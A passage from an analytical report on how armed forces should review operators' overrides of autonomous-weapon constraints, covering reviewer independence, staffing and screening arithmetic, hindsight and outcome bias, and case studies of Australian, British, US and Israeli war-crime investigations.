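| Immediate commander | Very low | High | Usually sufficient | Can stop the unit at once |
| Higher headquarters | Low to moderate | Moderate, with a view of other units | Full | Can stop many units, change limits and start disciplinary action |
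| Military legal adviser | Depends on whom the adviser serves | Good on law, weaker on tactics | Usually sufficient | Can only advise |
| Inspector general | Fairly high | Low at first | High, with possible exceptions | Can investigate and recommend |
| Legislature | High, but partisan | Low | Limited to some members and staff | Can change laws and budgets |
| International body | Highest | Lowest | Usually none | Usually depends on states' cooperation |

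Higher headquarters is the obvious recipient for the immediate notice because it can stop several units at once. But its staff also want the mission to succeed, and they may have supplied the intelligence behind the override. For example, staff officers who compiled a no-strike list have a stake in whether it is judged to have been out of date.

A lawyer from another command would be a more independent reviewer than the lawyer who advised the commander on the strike, because the latter would be reviewing her own advice.

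Inspectors general investigate misconduct and waste from outside the ordinary chain of command. The Pentagon's inspector general has legal protections, but the Secretary of Defense can block investigations that involve sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and the president can dismiss the inspector. An inspector starts with little idea of what the fight was like, so the quality of the review depends heavily on the record.

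Legislators would learn more from totals than from a stream of individual reports. These could include how many overrides operators made, how many were reviewed, and how many reviews are overdue. Legislators could then see if a force was filing thousands of reports and reading hardly any, and the totals need not reveal any unit's position.

An international body would be the most independent reviewer. The 1977 protocol provides for a fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only if the states involved have accepted its role. Most armies would not send foreigners live reports from a battle, but they might agree to deposit hashes with such a body instead. Prosecutions would still be hard. Arkin and colleagues, who wanted reports to go to international authorities, concede that establishing responsibility for war crimes is often "quite daunting", even through international courts.

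It makes sense to divide the work of reviewing overrides. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which uses many cases to prevent future harm, and from compliance oversight, which enforces the rules. Their framework is conceptual, so it does not show how well the division works in practice. For overrides, a duty officer at higher headquarters could decide whether to halt further attacks, and an inspector outside the chain of command could judge the case later. Engineers and trainers could study patterns across overrides. The console should send the first notice directly to the inspector and headquarters at the same time, so that nobody in between can decide not to forward it.

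### When the reviewer approved the override

If the report goes to the superior who gave the second approval, he reviews his own decision. The same problem arises if a general ordered the strike and the report goes to his staff.

Whoever reviews an override should not have approved, ordered or advised on it, and should not work for the most senior person involved. A major is unlikely to find fault with a colonel who writes his performance reports, even if the major had no part in the override. Suppose a lieutenant and a captain approve an override on the orders of the colonel who commands their brigade. The brigade's lawyer and the battalion commander both work for the colonel, so the report goes to the division above. If the defence minister approved the strike, nobody in the armed forces can review it independently, and neither can an inspector who reports to the minister, so the report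 would have to go to the legislature or a court.

Software can do most of this routing from the identities in the override record, but the record doesn't show that the colonel gave his order by phone. Each approver should therefore state separately on the form whether anyone else ordered or advised the override. A captain who hides the colonel's part then has to lie in writing, and the lieutenant's answer may contradict him.

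### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose, as an invented example, that a force's weapons carry out 1,000 engagements a day and operators make permissive overrides in 4 per cent of them. That produces 40 reports a day. If a full review takes six hours, the force needs 240 hours of work a day, or 30 reviewers working eight hours each. To cover every day of the year, the force would have to employ about 50 reviewers, if each works 1,700 hours a year.

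With only five reviewers on duty, the force could complete fewer than seven reviews a day, and about 1,000 overrides would be waiting after a month. Even an override reported immediately would then wait a long time for review.

The decision to halt further attacks cannot wait in the review queue. At forty reports a day, one would arrive every 36 minutes on average, so a duty officer who spends ten minutes on each could keep up. But overrides will tend to cluster because battles do, and ten reports arriving in one hour would take 100 minutes to handle, so headquarters would need a second officer on call.

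The force could use a quick screen, run by software or junior staff, to pick out suspicious overrides for full review. Suppose that 5 per cent of overrides, or two a day, are unjustified. Suppose also that the screen flags 80 per cent of the unjustified overrides (its sensitivity) and passes 85 per cent of the justified ones (its specificity).

| Overrides per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
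|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Justified | 5.7 | 32.3 | 38 |
| Total | 7.3 | 32.7 | 40 |

Full reviews of the flagged cases take about 44 hours a day, so five or six reviewers can do the work of 30. But only 1.6 of the 7.3 overrides flagged each day, or 22 per cent, are unjustified, so a flag is a reason to look at a case but far from proof of misconduct. If only 1 per cent of all overrides were unjustified, the same screen would flag 6.3 a day and only about one in 20 of those would be unjustified, so reviewers may become less careful after clearing many cases in a row.

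The screen also misses 0.4 unjustified overrides a day, or 146 a year, so the force should not treat the unflagged cases as cleared. It could fully review a random tenth of them, about 3.3 a day, which would take another 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half more reviewers. This would catch only one unjustified override every 25 days, so it is a poor way of finding offenders.

The random sample is still worth reviewing because it tests the screen. After 100 days, reviewers would have examined about 327 unflagged cases and should have found about four bad ones. Finding four would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent, which is imprecise, but finding fifteen would be a clear sign that the screen was missing far more than expected. Random selection also makes the system harder to game, because operators who learn which phrases in a stated reason avoid a flag could still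 have their cases reviewed.

The force should keep the records of unflagged overrides and reopen a case if new evidence arrives, such as a complaint from a family or a hospital's casualty list. It also needs to test the screen before relying on it, for example by reviewing every override for the first month. At two unjustified overrides a day, that would give 60 known bad cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80 per cent to within about 10 percentage points. The force would need all 30 reviewers on duty every day that month, and they would have to judge the cases correctly.

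## Judging whether an override was justified

A reviewer who opens record 412, the strike on a launcher 240 metres from a school, has six questions to answer, preferably in this order:

1. Was the constraint rightly triggered?
2. What did the operator know?
3. Was there time to seek approval?
4. Was the attack lawful?
5. Was the stated reason true?
6. What should change?

Software can correctly apply a limit to a place that should no longer be on the list of protected sites. When the limit is a minimum distance from a school, the reviewer therefore checks the measured distance and then whether the building was still in use as a school. If the software measured the distance to the wrong building, the operator overrode a software error rather than a valid limit, and engineers do most of the remaining work.

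The reviewer should consider both what the operator knew and what she could have found out in the time she had. She saw the warning that the occupancy report was old, but the reviewer also needs to know whether she could have quickly opened a newer one.

The reviewer should use the video, not the operator's memory, to estimate how much time the operator had. If headquarters usually takes four minutes to answer and the launcher was a minute from firing, she could not have got an answer in time. But if she had already been watching the launcher for half an hour, she created most of the emergency herself by not asking earlier.

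Reviewers judge lawfulness after establishing these facts, because it depends on all of them. An override that permits an unlawful attack is never justified, but an override can also be unjustified when the attack is lawful. This would happen, for instance, if the rules of engagement allowed only a general to approve strikes near schools and a lower-ranking officer approved the override.

The operator's reason comes late in the review because a reviewer who starts with "School evacuated" will probably look for signs of an evacuation. The last question applies even when everyone behaved well.

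### The facts as they appeared at the time

Reviewers have to judge an attack on the facts as they appeared to the person who decided on it. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose army retreated through the Norwegian province of Finnmark in late 1944. He ordered the inhabitants out and had their homes destroyed, mistakenly believing that Soviet forces were pursuing him. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), he argued that military necessity required the destruction, given the situation "as it then appeared to him". American judges accepted this argument in 1948 and acquitted him on that charge, but convicted him on others.

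The prosecution had evidence that the general knew better. It argued, according to the Nuremberg archive of Harvard Law School, that none of his troops had seen a Russian for more than a week when he gave the order, and that he knew the Russians had not tried to cross the river Tana. Even if the rule is sound, the verdict may be wrong, because the judges had to work out what he had believed more than three years earlier. A reviewer with images of both consoles is in a much better position.

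An operator's honest belief does not by itself justify an override. When the United Kingdom ratified the 1977 protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Under this standard, an operator who ignored a report on her screen can't plead ignorance of it. If she believed a school was full and fired on it anyway, later learning that it was empty does not excuse her.

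The protocol also puts duties on her superiors. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches by the forces under their control, suppress them where necessary and report them. A commander who learns that subordinates have committed a breach must, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal action. Under article 86, a commander can be liable for a breach he failed to prevent or punish, even if he didn't know of it, if he had information that should have enabled him to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

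A colonel who receives five override reports about strikes near occupied schools and opens none of them may be in a worse legal position after the sixth strike than a colonel who received no reports. This gives commanders a reason to read the reports, but also a reason to prefer a system that doesn't send them any.

Staff officers who only pass on an order are harder to judge. The judges in Rendulic's trial would not hold a chief of staff responsible for orders that he only checked for form and issued in his commander's name. But the United Nations War Crimes Commission notes that other courts convicted chiefs of staff who had been more closely and willingly involved. By analogy, a reviewer of a constraint change should ask whether the officer who entered the new limit had also argued for it.

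### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

Reviewers usually know how the attack turned out, which makes it hard to apply the Rendulic rule fairly. Hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even when the reviewer knows exactly how likely the bad outcome was.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Israeli students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students also read a final sentence that presented one of the four as what had happened. Students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Reporting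 an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons across the events, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Telling people to disregard the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked a new group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses than did students who believed the British had lost. Similarly, "occupancy report 9 days old" may look like a glaring warning to a reviewer who knows that children died, and like a routine notice to one who knows that the school was empty.

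Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in the main comparisons and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all of them. Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted in Rubin's post on preregistration, concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is.

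The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 American students rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk was the same. Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias in their ratings.

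Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The outcome's effect on how people rated the decision was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. It was still 0.64 among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so a reviewer may need to be told that the legal standard is different.

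People also judge a decision by what the alternative would have brought. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80 per cent chance of $300. Students rated his choice lower if they learned that the gamble would have paid off. Reviewers could show the same bias against an operator who lets a refusal stand if the launcher then kills soldiers.

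Lawyers and officers can also let a decision's outcome affect how they judge it. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested this bias on military decisions. According to Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?*, participants read the same facts, but some learned that civilians had died and others that none had. One case drew on the 2009 airstrike on stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan. Broude and Levy found a general tendency towards outcome bias, which expertise reduced somewhat. People who had made operational decisions themselves may have been less prone to it than legal experts, which is a reason to put a former operator on a review panel beside the lawyer, provided the operator never served with the unit.

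### Judging the decision before opening the outcome

People can't disregard an outcome on request, so it is better to withhold it from reviewers at first. A clerk can remove the outcome field from record 412, along with all video after 14:06:41, before the file reaches the reviewer. The clerk releases the rest only after the reviewer has answered the questions about the decision and signed a provisional verdict.

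Baron and Hershey point out that the outcome can still be fair evidence when the judge does not know everything the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. If rescuers find 30 children in a school that the operator called evacuated, a reviewer should ask again what the operator really saw. Reviewers should therefore be free to change a provisional verdict, but they should record the new fact that led them to change it. In this case, they could cite the dead children's bicycles being visible in the 14:02 footage, but the deaths alone would not be enough.

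This procedure fails if reviewers receive only the overrides that ended in disaster, because they will then know the outcome of every case. The force must also review harmless overrides. Suppose 100 operators each override the limit on equally poor evidence, and each override has a 5 per cent chance of killing civilians. About five will kill civilians. A force that investigates only those five will punish operators for bad luck and leave the other 95 to repeat the same mistake.

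Blinding a reviewer to the outcome won't work if they have seen the strike on the news. A reviewer from another theatre may not have heard of it, but if the reviewer does know the outcome from the start, the file should at least record that.

### Learning and punishment

An operator may know something about an override that no recording shows. For example, she may have ignored a warning because it appears forty times a day and is nearly always wrong. Engineers badly need to know this, but she would be unwise to tell a prosecutor.

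Protected reporting lets people describe their own mistakes without the account being used against them. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) supports this approach, drawing on research into staff appraisals to argue that people who expect punishment are more defensive and share less. American aviation has used protected reporting since the 1970s. Pilots send reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty. The scheme receives tens of thousands of reports a year, many of them about errors that no inspector saw.

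The aviation scheme does not protect deliberate violations, though, and every permissive override is deliberate. The case for immunity is also weaker when the console reports the override automatically, because the force then needs immunity only to encourage the operator to explain candidly why she did it.

Immunity can also protect criminals. In 2007 guards from the private company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. To get the facts quickly, State Department investigators required the guards to give statements and promised that prosecutors would not use them in a criminal case. In 2009 a judge threw out the charges because prosecutors had used the statements. An appeals court revived the case, but the first convictions came only in 2014, seven years after the killings. States have a duty to prosecute the gravest violations of the 1977 protocol, so a commander cannot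 promise immunity from prosecution for them.

A force can get much of the benefit by protecting people's statements without shielding their actions from investigation. Safety staff would interview the operator and keep her words from investigators, who would work from the machine record and other witnesses. To avoid repeating the Blackwater problem, a lawyer from outside the chain of command should read the machine record first and delay the interview if the record suggests a crime. The force would therefore learn from the worst cases last. The law leaves room for such arrangements. *Whose perception of justice?*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, notes that states must investigate possible violations, but that the law of war gives very little explicit guidance on how.

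### What after-action reviews are known to improve

Armed forces already use reviews to learn. In an after-action review, or debrief, the people involved discuss what happened in a recent exercise or operation and what they should do differently. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 units (individuals or teams) and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or about 25 per cent. Without three unusually strong results, the figure falls to 0.54. This is a large improvement for debriefs that took 18 minutes on average.

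*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an effect of 0.79 on a broader set of training measures. It also found that objective recordings consistently made the reviews more effective. But Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference between debriefs with video or similar aids and those without, so the value of recordings for learning is less certain than their value as evidence.

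Neither figure shows that reviewing overrides would reduce unjustified ones. Forty of the 46 samples in the earlier analysis came from simulated tasks and only six from real work. The analysis measured how well people did a task, such as treating a patient, not whether they obeyed a limit or whether reviewers judged them correctly. It also excluded punitive reviews by definition, so it cannot show how much people would still learn if a review could end their careers. Other experiments address the separate question of whether people decide better when they expect to be held to account.

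Reviews in a real war can also lack detail. Carius, Dodge and colleagues examined 591 after-action reviews of casualty care in Afghanistan. The people who completed the reviews left the section on improvements blank in 23 per cent of them and wrote that none were needed in another 13 per cent.

### The school strike, judged twice

Record 412, with its stated reason "School evacuated. Launcher preparing to fire.", could describe a sound override or a reckless one.

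| Question | Override right, constraint wrong | Override wrong, constraint right |
|---|---|---|
| Was the constraint rightly triggered? | The distance was correct, but the school had closed a week earlier and was still on the list | Yes; displaced families were living in the school |
| What did the operator know? | A message that morning confirmed the closure, and the video showed chained gates | She had only the old report, and the video showed washing in the yard |
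| Was there time to seek approval? | No; the crew had raised the launch tube and could fire within a minute | Yes; the tube was down and the crew were eating |
| Was the attack lawful? | Yes, on what she knew | Probably not; she had reason to doubt the report and time to check it |
| Was the stated reason true? | Yes | No |
| What should change? | Take the school off the list, and send closure notices to the people who maintain it | Keep the limit, discipline the operator, and ask the commander about his 14 seconds |
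| Outcome, opened last | A caretaker had come back unannounced, and the blast killed him | The families were out collecting food, and nobody was hurt |

A reviewer who saw the last row first could easily misjudge both cases. The caretaker's death is a good reason to search the video again for any sign of him. If the video shows none, the override remains justified, though the force may still owe his family compensation and an explanation.

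The reckless strike is a matter for discipline rather than a war crimes court, because an attack of this kind is a grave breach of the 1977 protocol only if it causes death or serious injury. Neither version justifies changing the 300-metre distance, because the fault was one outdated entry in the list.

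## Military reviews that relied on the unit's own account

No armed force seems to have published its reviews of overrides on an autonomous weapon. The closest evidence comes from raids and air strikes in which soldiers killed people and then sent their own account up the chain of command. Rules of engagement, not software, limited what these soldiers could do. Reviewers often had little more than the soldiers' account, which is equivalent to an operator's stated reason for an override.

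### Australia

In 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked for an inquiry into rumours that special forces had murdered people in Afghanistan. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) gave the job to Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general. Over four years, Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses and went through more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images.

The result, IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), gives credible information that 25 current or former members of the armed forces took part in unlawfully killing 39 people and cruelly treating two others. Most of the dead were prisoners, and none of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle. "Credible information" means roughly reasonable grounds for suspicion, which is weaker than a finding that the crime probably happened. The inquiry found the suspicions unsubstantiated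 in 39 of the 64 incidents on which it reached a view.

Soldiers' reports on their operations seldom led anyone to suspect murder. Some soldiers carried spare pistols, radios or grenades, known as "throwdowns", which they put beside a body before photographing it. IGADF thinks this probably began as a way to avoid questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Later, soldiers used the practice to hide deliberate killings. If reviewers of overrides treat every awkward fact as a sign of guilt, honest operators will likewise learn to alter the record, and dishonest ones can then use the same methods.

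Staff officers saw higher headquarters as over-enthusiastic in its scrutiny and worded reports to avoid attracting its interest. The language became "boilerplate", and soldiers embellished even their accounts of lawful engagements. The staff officers did not know that they were concealing crimes, because patrols had given them false information.

Military lawyers unintentionally contributed to the problem. The Lieber Institute's *Lessons for Legal Advisors from the Brereton Report* (2021), by the US Army lawyer Matt Montazzoli, describes how soldiers asked legal advisers to check that reports used the right terms for the rules of engagement. The advisers put the soldiers' words into legal language, and soldiers then repeated these "magic words" in later reports, regardless of what had happened. For example, if a soldier says that a man ran out of a house, a lawyer might ask whether he was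 running towards a firing position. Once the lawyer has written that down, the next patrol knows to use the same phrase when another man runs.

Montazzoli recommends that lawyers return a draft with comments instead of rewriting it. An override system could also save every version of the stated reason, so that a reviewer can see what the operator wrote before anyone helped her.

Afghans complained about killings, and the armed forces looked into some of them. An officer would carry out a "quick assessment", sometimes followed by a slower formal inquiry. But these officers tended to assume that complaints were insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation, and generally set out to gather evidence against them. The officers who ran the formal inquiries lacked some of the skills needed for what was in effect a murder investigation.

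Senior headquarters then had an operational report, a quick assessment and perhaps an inquiry with the same findings, and they trusted these more than they should have. All three depended heavily on what the same few soldiers had said, so their agreement was weak evidence.

Commanders nearby could not see much either, because they usually watched from a distance, for sound tactical reasons, while corporals and sergeants led the patrols inside the target compound. IGADF found no evidence that commanders above patrol level knew of the murders or were recklessly indifferent to them, though it held them morally responsible for what happened under their command. Junior soldiers in the Special Air Service Regiment saw their patrol commander as a "demigod" who could make or break their careers. The inquiry found credible information that some patrol commanders ordered junior soldiers to shoot a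 prisoner as their first kill. Two-person authorisation would give little protection if the second person's career depended so heavily on the first.

The reviews failed to detect the killings, so they could not deter them. The inquiry describes a sense of impunity among soldiers who knew how to word a report. No one could assign responsibility or correct the unit's practices while the official record showed nothing wrong.

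The inquiry got witnesses to talk partly by offering them immunity. They had to answer its questions, even if the answers incriminated them, but prosecutors could not use those answers, or any evidence that the answers led to, against the same witness. IGADF thinks that without this protection it would probably not have uncovered the killings, at least not to the same extent. The protection also means that some people who took part cannot be prosecuted. The inquiry gave priority to soldiers who had ordered killings over subordinates who had carried them out, and recommended that police investigate 19 people.

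It also recommended official helmet cameras, on the grounds that they might do more than any other single measure to ensure that force is used lawfully. It recommended that Australia compensate victims' families without waiting for convictions, hold staff accountable for honest reporting, and revoke the task group's award for outstanding service. The government set up an Office of the Special Investigator to pursue the criminal cases. In 2021 the defence minister let the task group keep its collective award, but in 2024 the government stripped some commanders of their medals.

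Prosecutors have charged two men, including Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living veteran, whom police arrested in April 2026. Associated Press' *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) lists two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it, over five deaths in 2009 and 2012. A civil court found in 2023, on the balance of probabilities, that he was involved in four unlawful killings, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. He denies all of the allegations, and in October he said in a radio interview that he "didn't bloody murder anyone", as quoted in The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

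The other accused is Oliver Schulz. Prosecutors allege that he shot an Afghan man three times in the head in a wheat field in 2012, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to Mediafax's *Fost militar australian acuzat de comiterea a 5 crime de război*. His trial should begin in February 2027, more than six years after the inquiry reported.

Part of the delay comes from lost evidence. In News Ghana's *Australia's Most Decorated Living Soldier Charged With Afghan War Crimes*, Ross Barnett, who directs the special investigator's cases, says his staff cannot reach the crime scenes and have no site plans, recovered bullets or blood analysis.

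An automatic record sent outside the unit would probably have helped in Australia if it had begun before the shooting. A soldier can put a pistol beside a body before taking a photograph, but he would find it much harder to stage video that was already being transmitted when he fired. Patrol commanders might have responded by taking prisoners out of the camera's view, so any gap in the recording would also have needed an explanation.

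### Britain

The British case is still mostly allegations. A statutory inquiry under a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave, is examining whether special forces, chiefly the Special Air Service (SAS), unlawfully killed Afghans between mid-2010 and mid-2013 on night raids meant to detain suspects. *Who Dares, Kills?* (Reid, 2025) reports that the families' lawyers count at least 80 suspicious deaths on more than 30 raids. The inquiry has made no findings yet. When the government announced the inquiry, ministers maintained that there had not been enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Some former SAS soldiers call the inquiry a "witch hunt", according to The Week's *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*.

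Documents from the time show that officers at special forces headquarters in London doubted the unit's reports. Several reports each described an Afghan man who had surrendered, went back into a building to help soldiers search it, and suddenly grabbed a rifle or grenade. One staff officer complained in February 2011 that this was the eighth such case and that "you couldn't MAKE IT UP!"

The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2* reports that the officer in charge of operations at headquarters, whom the inquiry calls N1466, noticed that unit reports often listed more enemy dead than weapons recovered. On one raid that February, according to Reid, soldiers killed eight people and recovered four weapons. N1466 accepted that a single case could have an innocent explanation, such as heavy fire into a building that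 killed people who were not shooting. But he was alarmed that it kept happening in a force that trained to very high standards for fighting inside buildings.

Dividing deaths by weapons is an easy way to screen reports, and it worked even though N1466 could not check any single account. But soldiers can defeat it just by planting a weapon beside every body, which makes the ratio look perfect. Former members of British special forces and their Afghan partners have alleged that British soldiers planted weapons, much as Australians did.

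Another headquarters officer, N1788, said in a police statement published by the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan that incident reports usually arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that slow reporting was not the problem.

In April 2011, N1466 asked N1788 to do an informal statistical review of recent operations. According to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1788's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*, N1788 first heard the concern described as "evidence of inefficient practice". He then helped review the tactic of sending Afghan men back into buildings. He told the inquiry that the unit's reports did not have enough detail to understand what was going on, and that he had warned a colleague to be careful about questioning tactical actions they had not taken part in.

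Because the deaths were treated as a problem of tactics, nobody treated them as possible murders. According to LBC, a senior officer told the inquiry that the director of special forces had failed to "ever talk about possible criminal activity". The Morning Star reports that the former chief of staff thought headquarters had kept the allegations from the military police because an investigation could disrupt operations and damage morale.

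N1466 said he gave the director clear evidence in 2011 and that the director wanted it suppressed. He went to the head of the army's police himself only in January 2015, after learning that the pattern had continued into 2013. He regretted the delay and explained that he had grown up in a tight-knit community where a few changed words in an annual appraisal could end an officer's chances of promotion. People outside headquarters also met resistance. Bicer (2026), in *British inquiry hears claims of prisoner abuse, unlawful killings*, reports that an army reservist who questioned the killing of three brothers in 2012 said a colleague called him a "Taliban-loving apologist".

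If this evidence is right, reviewers at headquarters detected the problem within weeks, but their review neither deterred further killings nor established who was responsible. The evidence also shows that prompt reporting is not enough, since the reports left the unit within a day but went to people who did not act on them. Sending a copy straight to the military police could have taken the decision away from the director. That copy would have needed to include the figures for deaths and weapons over many raids, since any single report might have looked plausible.

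The military police also had trouble getting evidence in Operation Cestro, their investigation of a raid in October 2012 in which a soldier shot dead a 12-year-old boy and three teenagers. The unit's first report blamed Afghan partner forces. Reid says soldiers later admitted this was false. By the time the police asked for evidence, someone had recorded over the aerial video, the backup was missing, and the recovered weapons had gone for recycling or parts. The police referred three soldiers to prosecutors, one on suspicion of murder, but in 2015 the prosecutors decided they did not have enough evidence.

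A larger investigation, Operation Northmoor, examined 675 allegations between 2014 and 2019 and referred nobody for prosecution. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable whom the inquiry asked to review both operations, called Northmoor's closure "inappropriate and premature", according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. He thought Cestro was broadly sound, though he may revise his conclusions after hearing from Northmoor's staff. Reid also reports that someone deleted an unknown amount of data from a special forces server shortly before investigators arrived, despite an order not to. Outside copies would have been most useful here, because they would have survived both deliberate and careless losses.

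The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan is now testing the unit's reports against photographs that soldiers took at the scene. Its *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026) describes a panel of experts in pathology, ballistics, blood patterns and trauma. The experts study the images separately, answer standard questions about each raid, and then meet to judge how far the images support the written account. Other staff are checking whether the same weapon appears beside bodies on different raids.

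*Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (Overton, 2026) reports that investigators have found 10,000 photographs from the raids. *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) reports that the inquiry's lead barrister said in November that some of them may be evidence of war crimes. If so, part of the evidence against the unit's reports came from its own cameras, and for more than a decade nobody properly compared the photographs with the reports.

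The inquiry had cost £58 million by September 2026, according to Overton (2026) in *Afghan Special Forces inquiry has cost £58m*. That month it also emerged that the defence ministry held a further 97 million files, of which it thought about 1,200 might be relevant. Lawyers expect a report in 2028 at the earliest, some 15 years after the last raids in question. Most of the SAS personnel investigators approached have refused to answer questions. The Australian inquiry heard from many more insiders after offering them immunity, but other differences between the two inquiries could also explain this.

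### The United States

*In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), examined 228 US military investigations of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators went beyond the military's own records to visit the site in 16 per cent of cases and to interview civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent.

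The New York Times found far lower figures for the air war against Islamic State. Azmat Khan's *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) drew on 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties. Investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

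The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Khan's files were assessments of whether a claim was credible, which staff mostly made at a desk, while the Columbia and CIVIC sample included fuller investigations. The wars also differed, since American troops controlled much of the ground in Afghanistan, but investigators could not enter Mosul while Islamic State held it. The lack of access does not explain why staff so rarely telephoned survivors or went to the site once the fighting was over.

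A desk assessment can easily miss civilian deaths even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a man reports that an air strike killed six members of his family at home. Staff search the strike log for an attack at that place and time. If they find none, they reject the claim, though the log may have the wrong coordinates. If they find the strike, they check the video, and they may still reject the claim because the video shows a roof and nobody outside. Both the log and the video come from the force that dropped the bomb, and neither can show who was in the house.

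In *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), the research organisation RAND assessed the Pentagon's procedures as a whole and concluded that the standard for accepting a report of civilian deaths was higher in practice than the military claimed. Later that year, the Pentagon adopted a plan to improve its procedures, but it has since cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

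Review failed here mainly at detection and improvement. Commanders who confirm few civilian deaths will conclude that their methods are precise and see little reason to change them. An automatic record would have helped staff match a family's claim to the right strike, but it could not have shown who was inside the building. A force that reviews overrides therefore needs people who can visit sites or at least telephone witnesses, especially when the operator justified the override by saying a building was empty.

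### Israel

The Israeli army has traditionally relied on operational debriefings, in which soldiers explain to their own commanders what they did. Israeli law keeps these debriefings confidential and generally stops prosecutors from using them as evidence, so that soldiers will speak freely. But military lawyers also used them to decide whether to open a criminal investigation. The government-appointed Turkel Commission objected to this in 2013 and recommended a separate fact-finding team, which the army set up in 2014.

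Outside groups have counted the outcomes of complaints and investigations. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem followed the cases it had referred to the army since late 2000. Another Israeli group, Yesh Din, used the army's figures for all complaints of harm to Palestinians or their property. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, searched English-language news for investigations the army announced during the Gaza war.

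| Count | Period | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B'Tselem | 2000 to 2016 | 739 referrals | 25 led to charges (3.4 per cent) |
| Yesh Din | 2017 to 2021 | 1,260 complaints | 11 led to charges (0.9 per cent) |
| Action on Armed Violence | October 2023 to June 2025 | 52 investigations | 1 prison sentence, 5 other findings of violations, 7 closed without fault, 39 with no reported outcome |

B'Tselem stopped referring cases in 2016 because it concluded that the system served mainly to protect soldiers. The army disagrees, and told the Guardian in 2025 that it initially examines every report of misconduct, whatever its source, then sends the case to the military police if the evidence justifies it, or to the fact-finding team.

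These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A complaint does not prove a crime, and some of the killings may have been lawful. In the most recent count, three-quarters of the cases had no reported outcome, which does not mean the soldiers were acquitted. One would expect a charge rate of 1 or 3 per cent if the army protects its soldiers, but the rate could also be that low because the army receives many complaints it cannot prove.

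The figures show that reviews very rarely assigned criminal responsibility, so a soldier who knew them would have little reason to fear prosecution. How often reviewers missed a crime is unknown, because outsiders cannot read most of the files. A court or another outside body that held an automatic record could help estimate this by drawing a random sample of closed cases and comparing each soldier's account with the recording.

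### When internal reports worked

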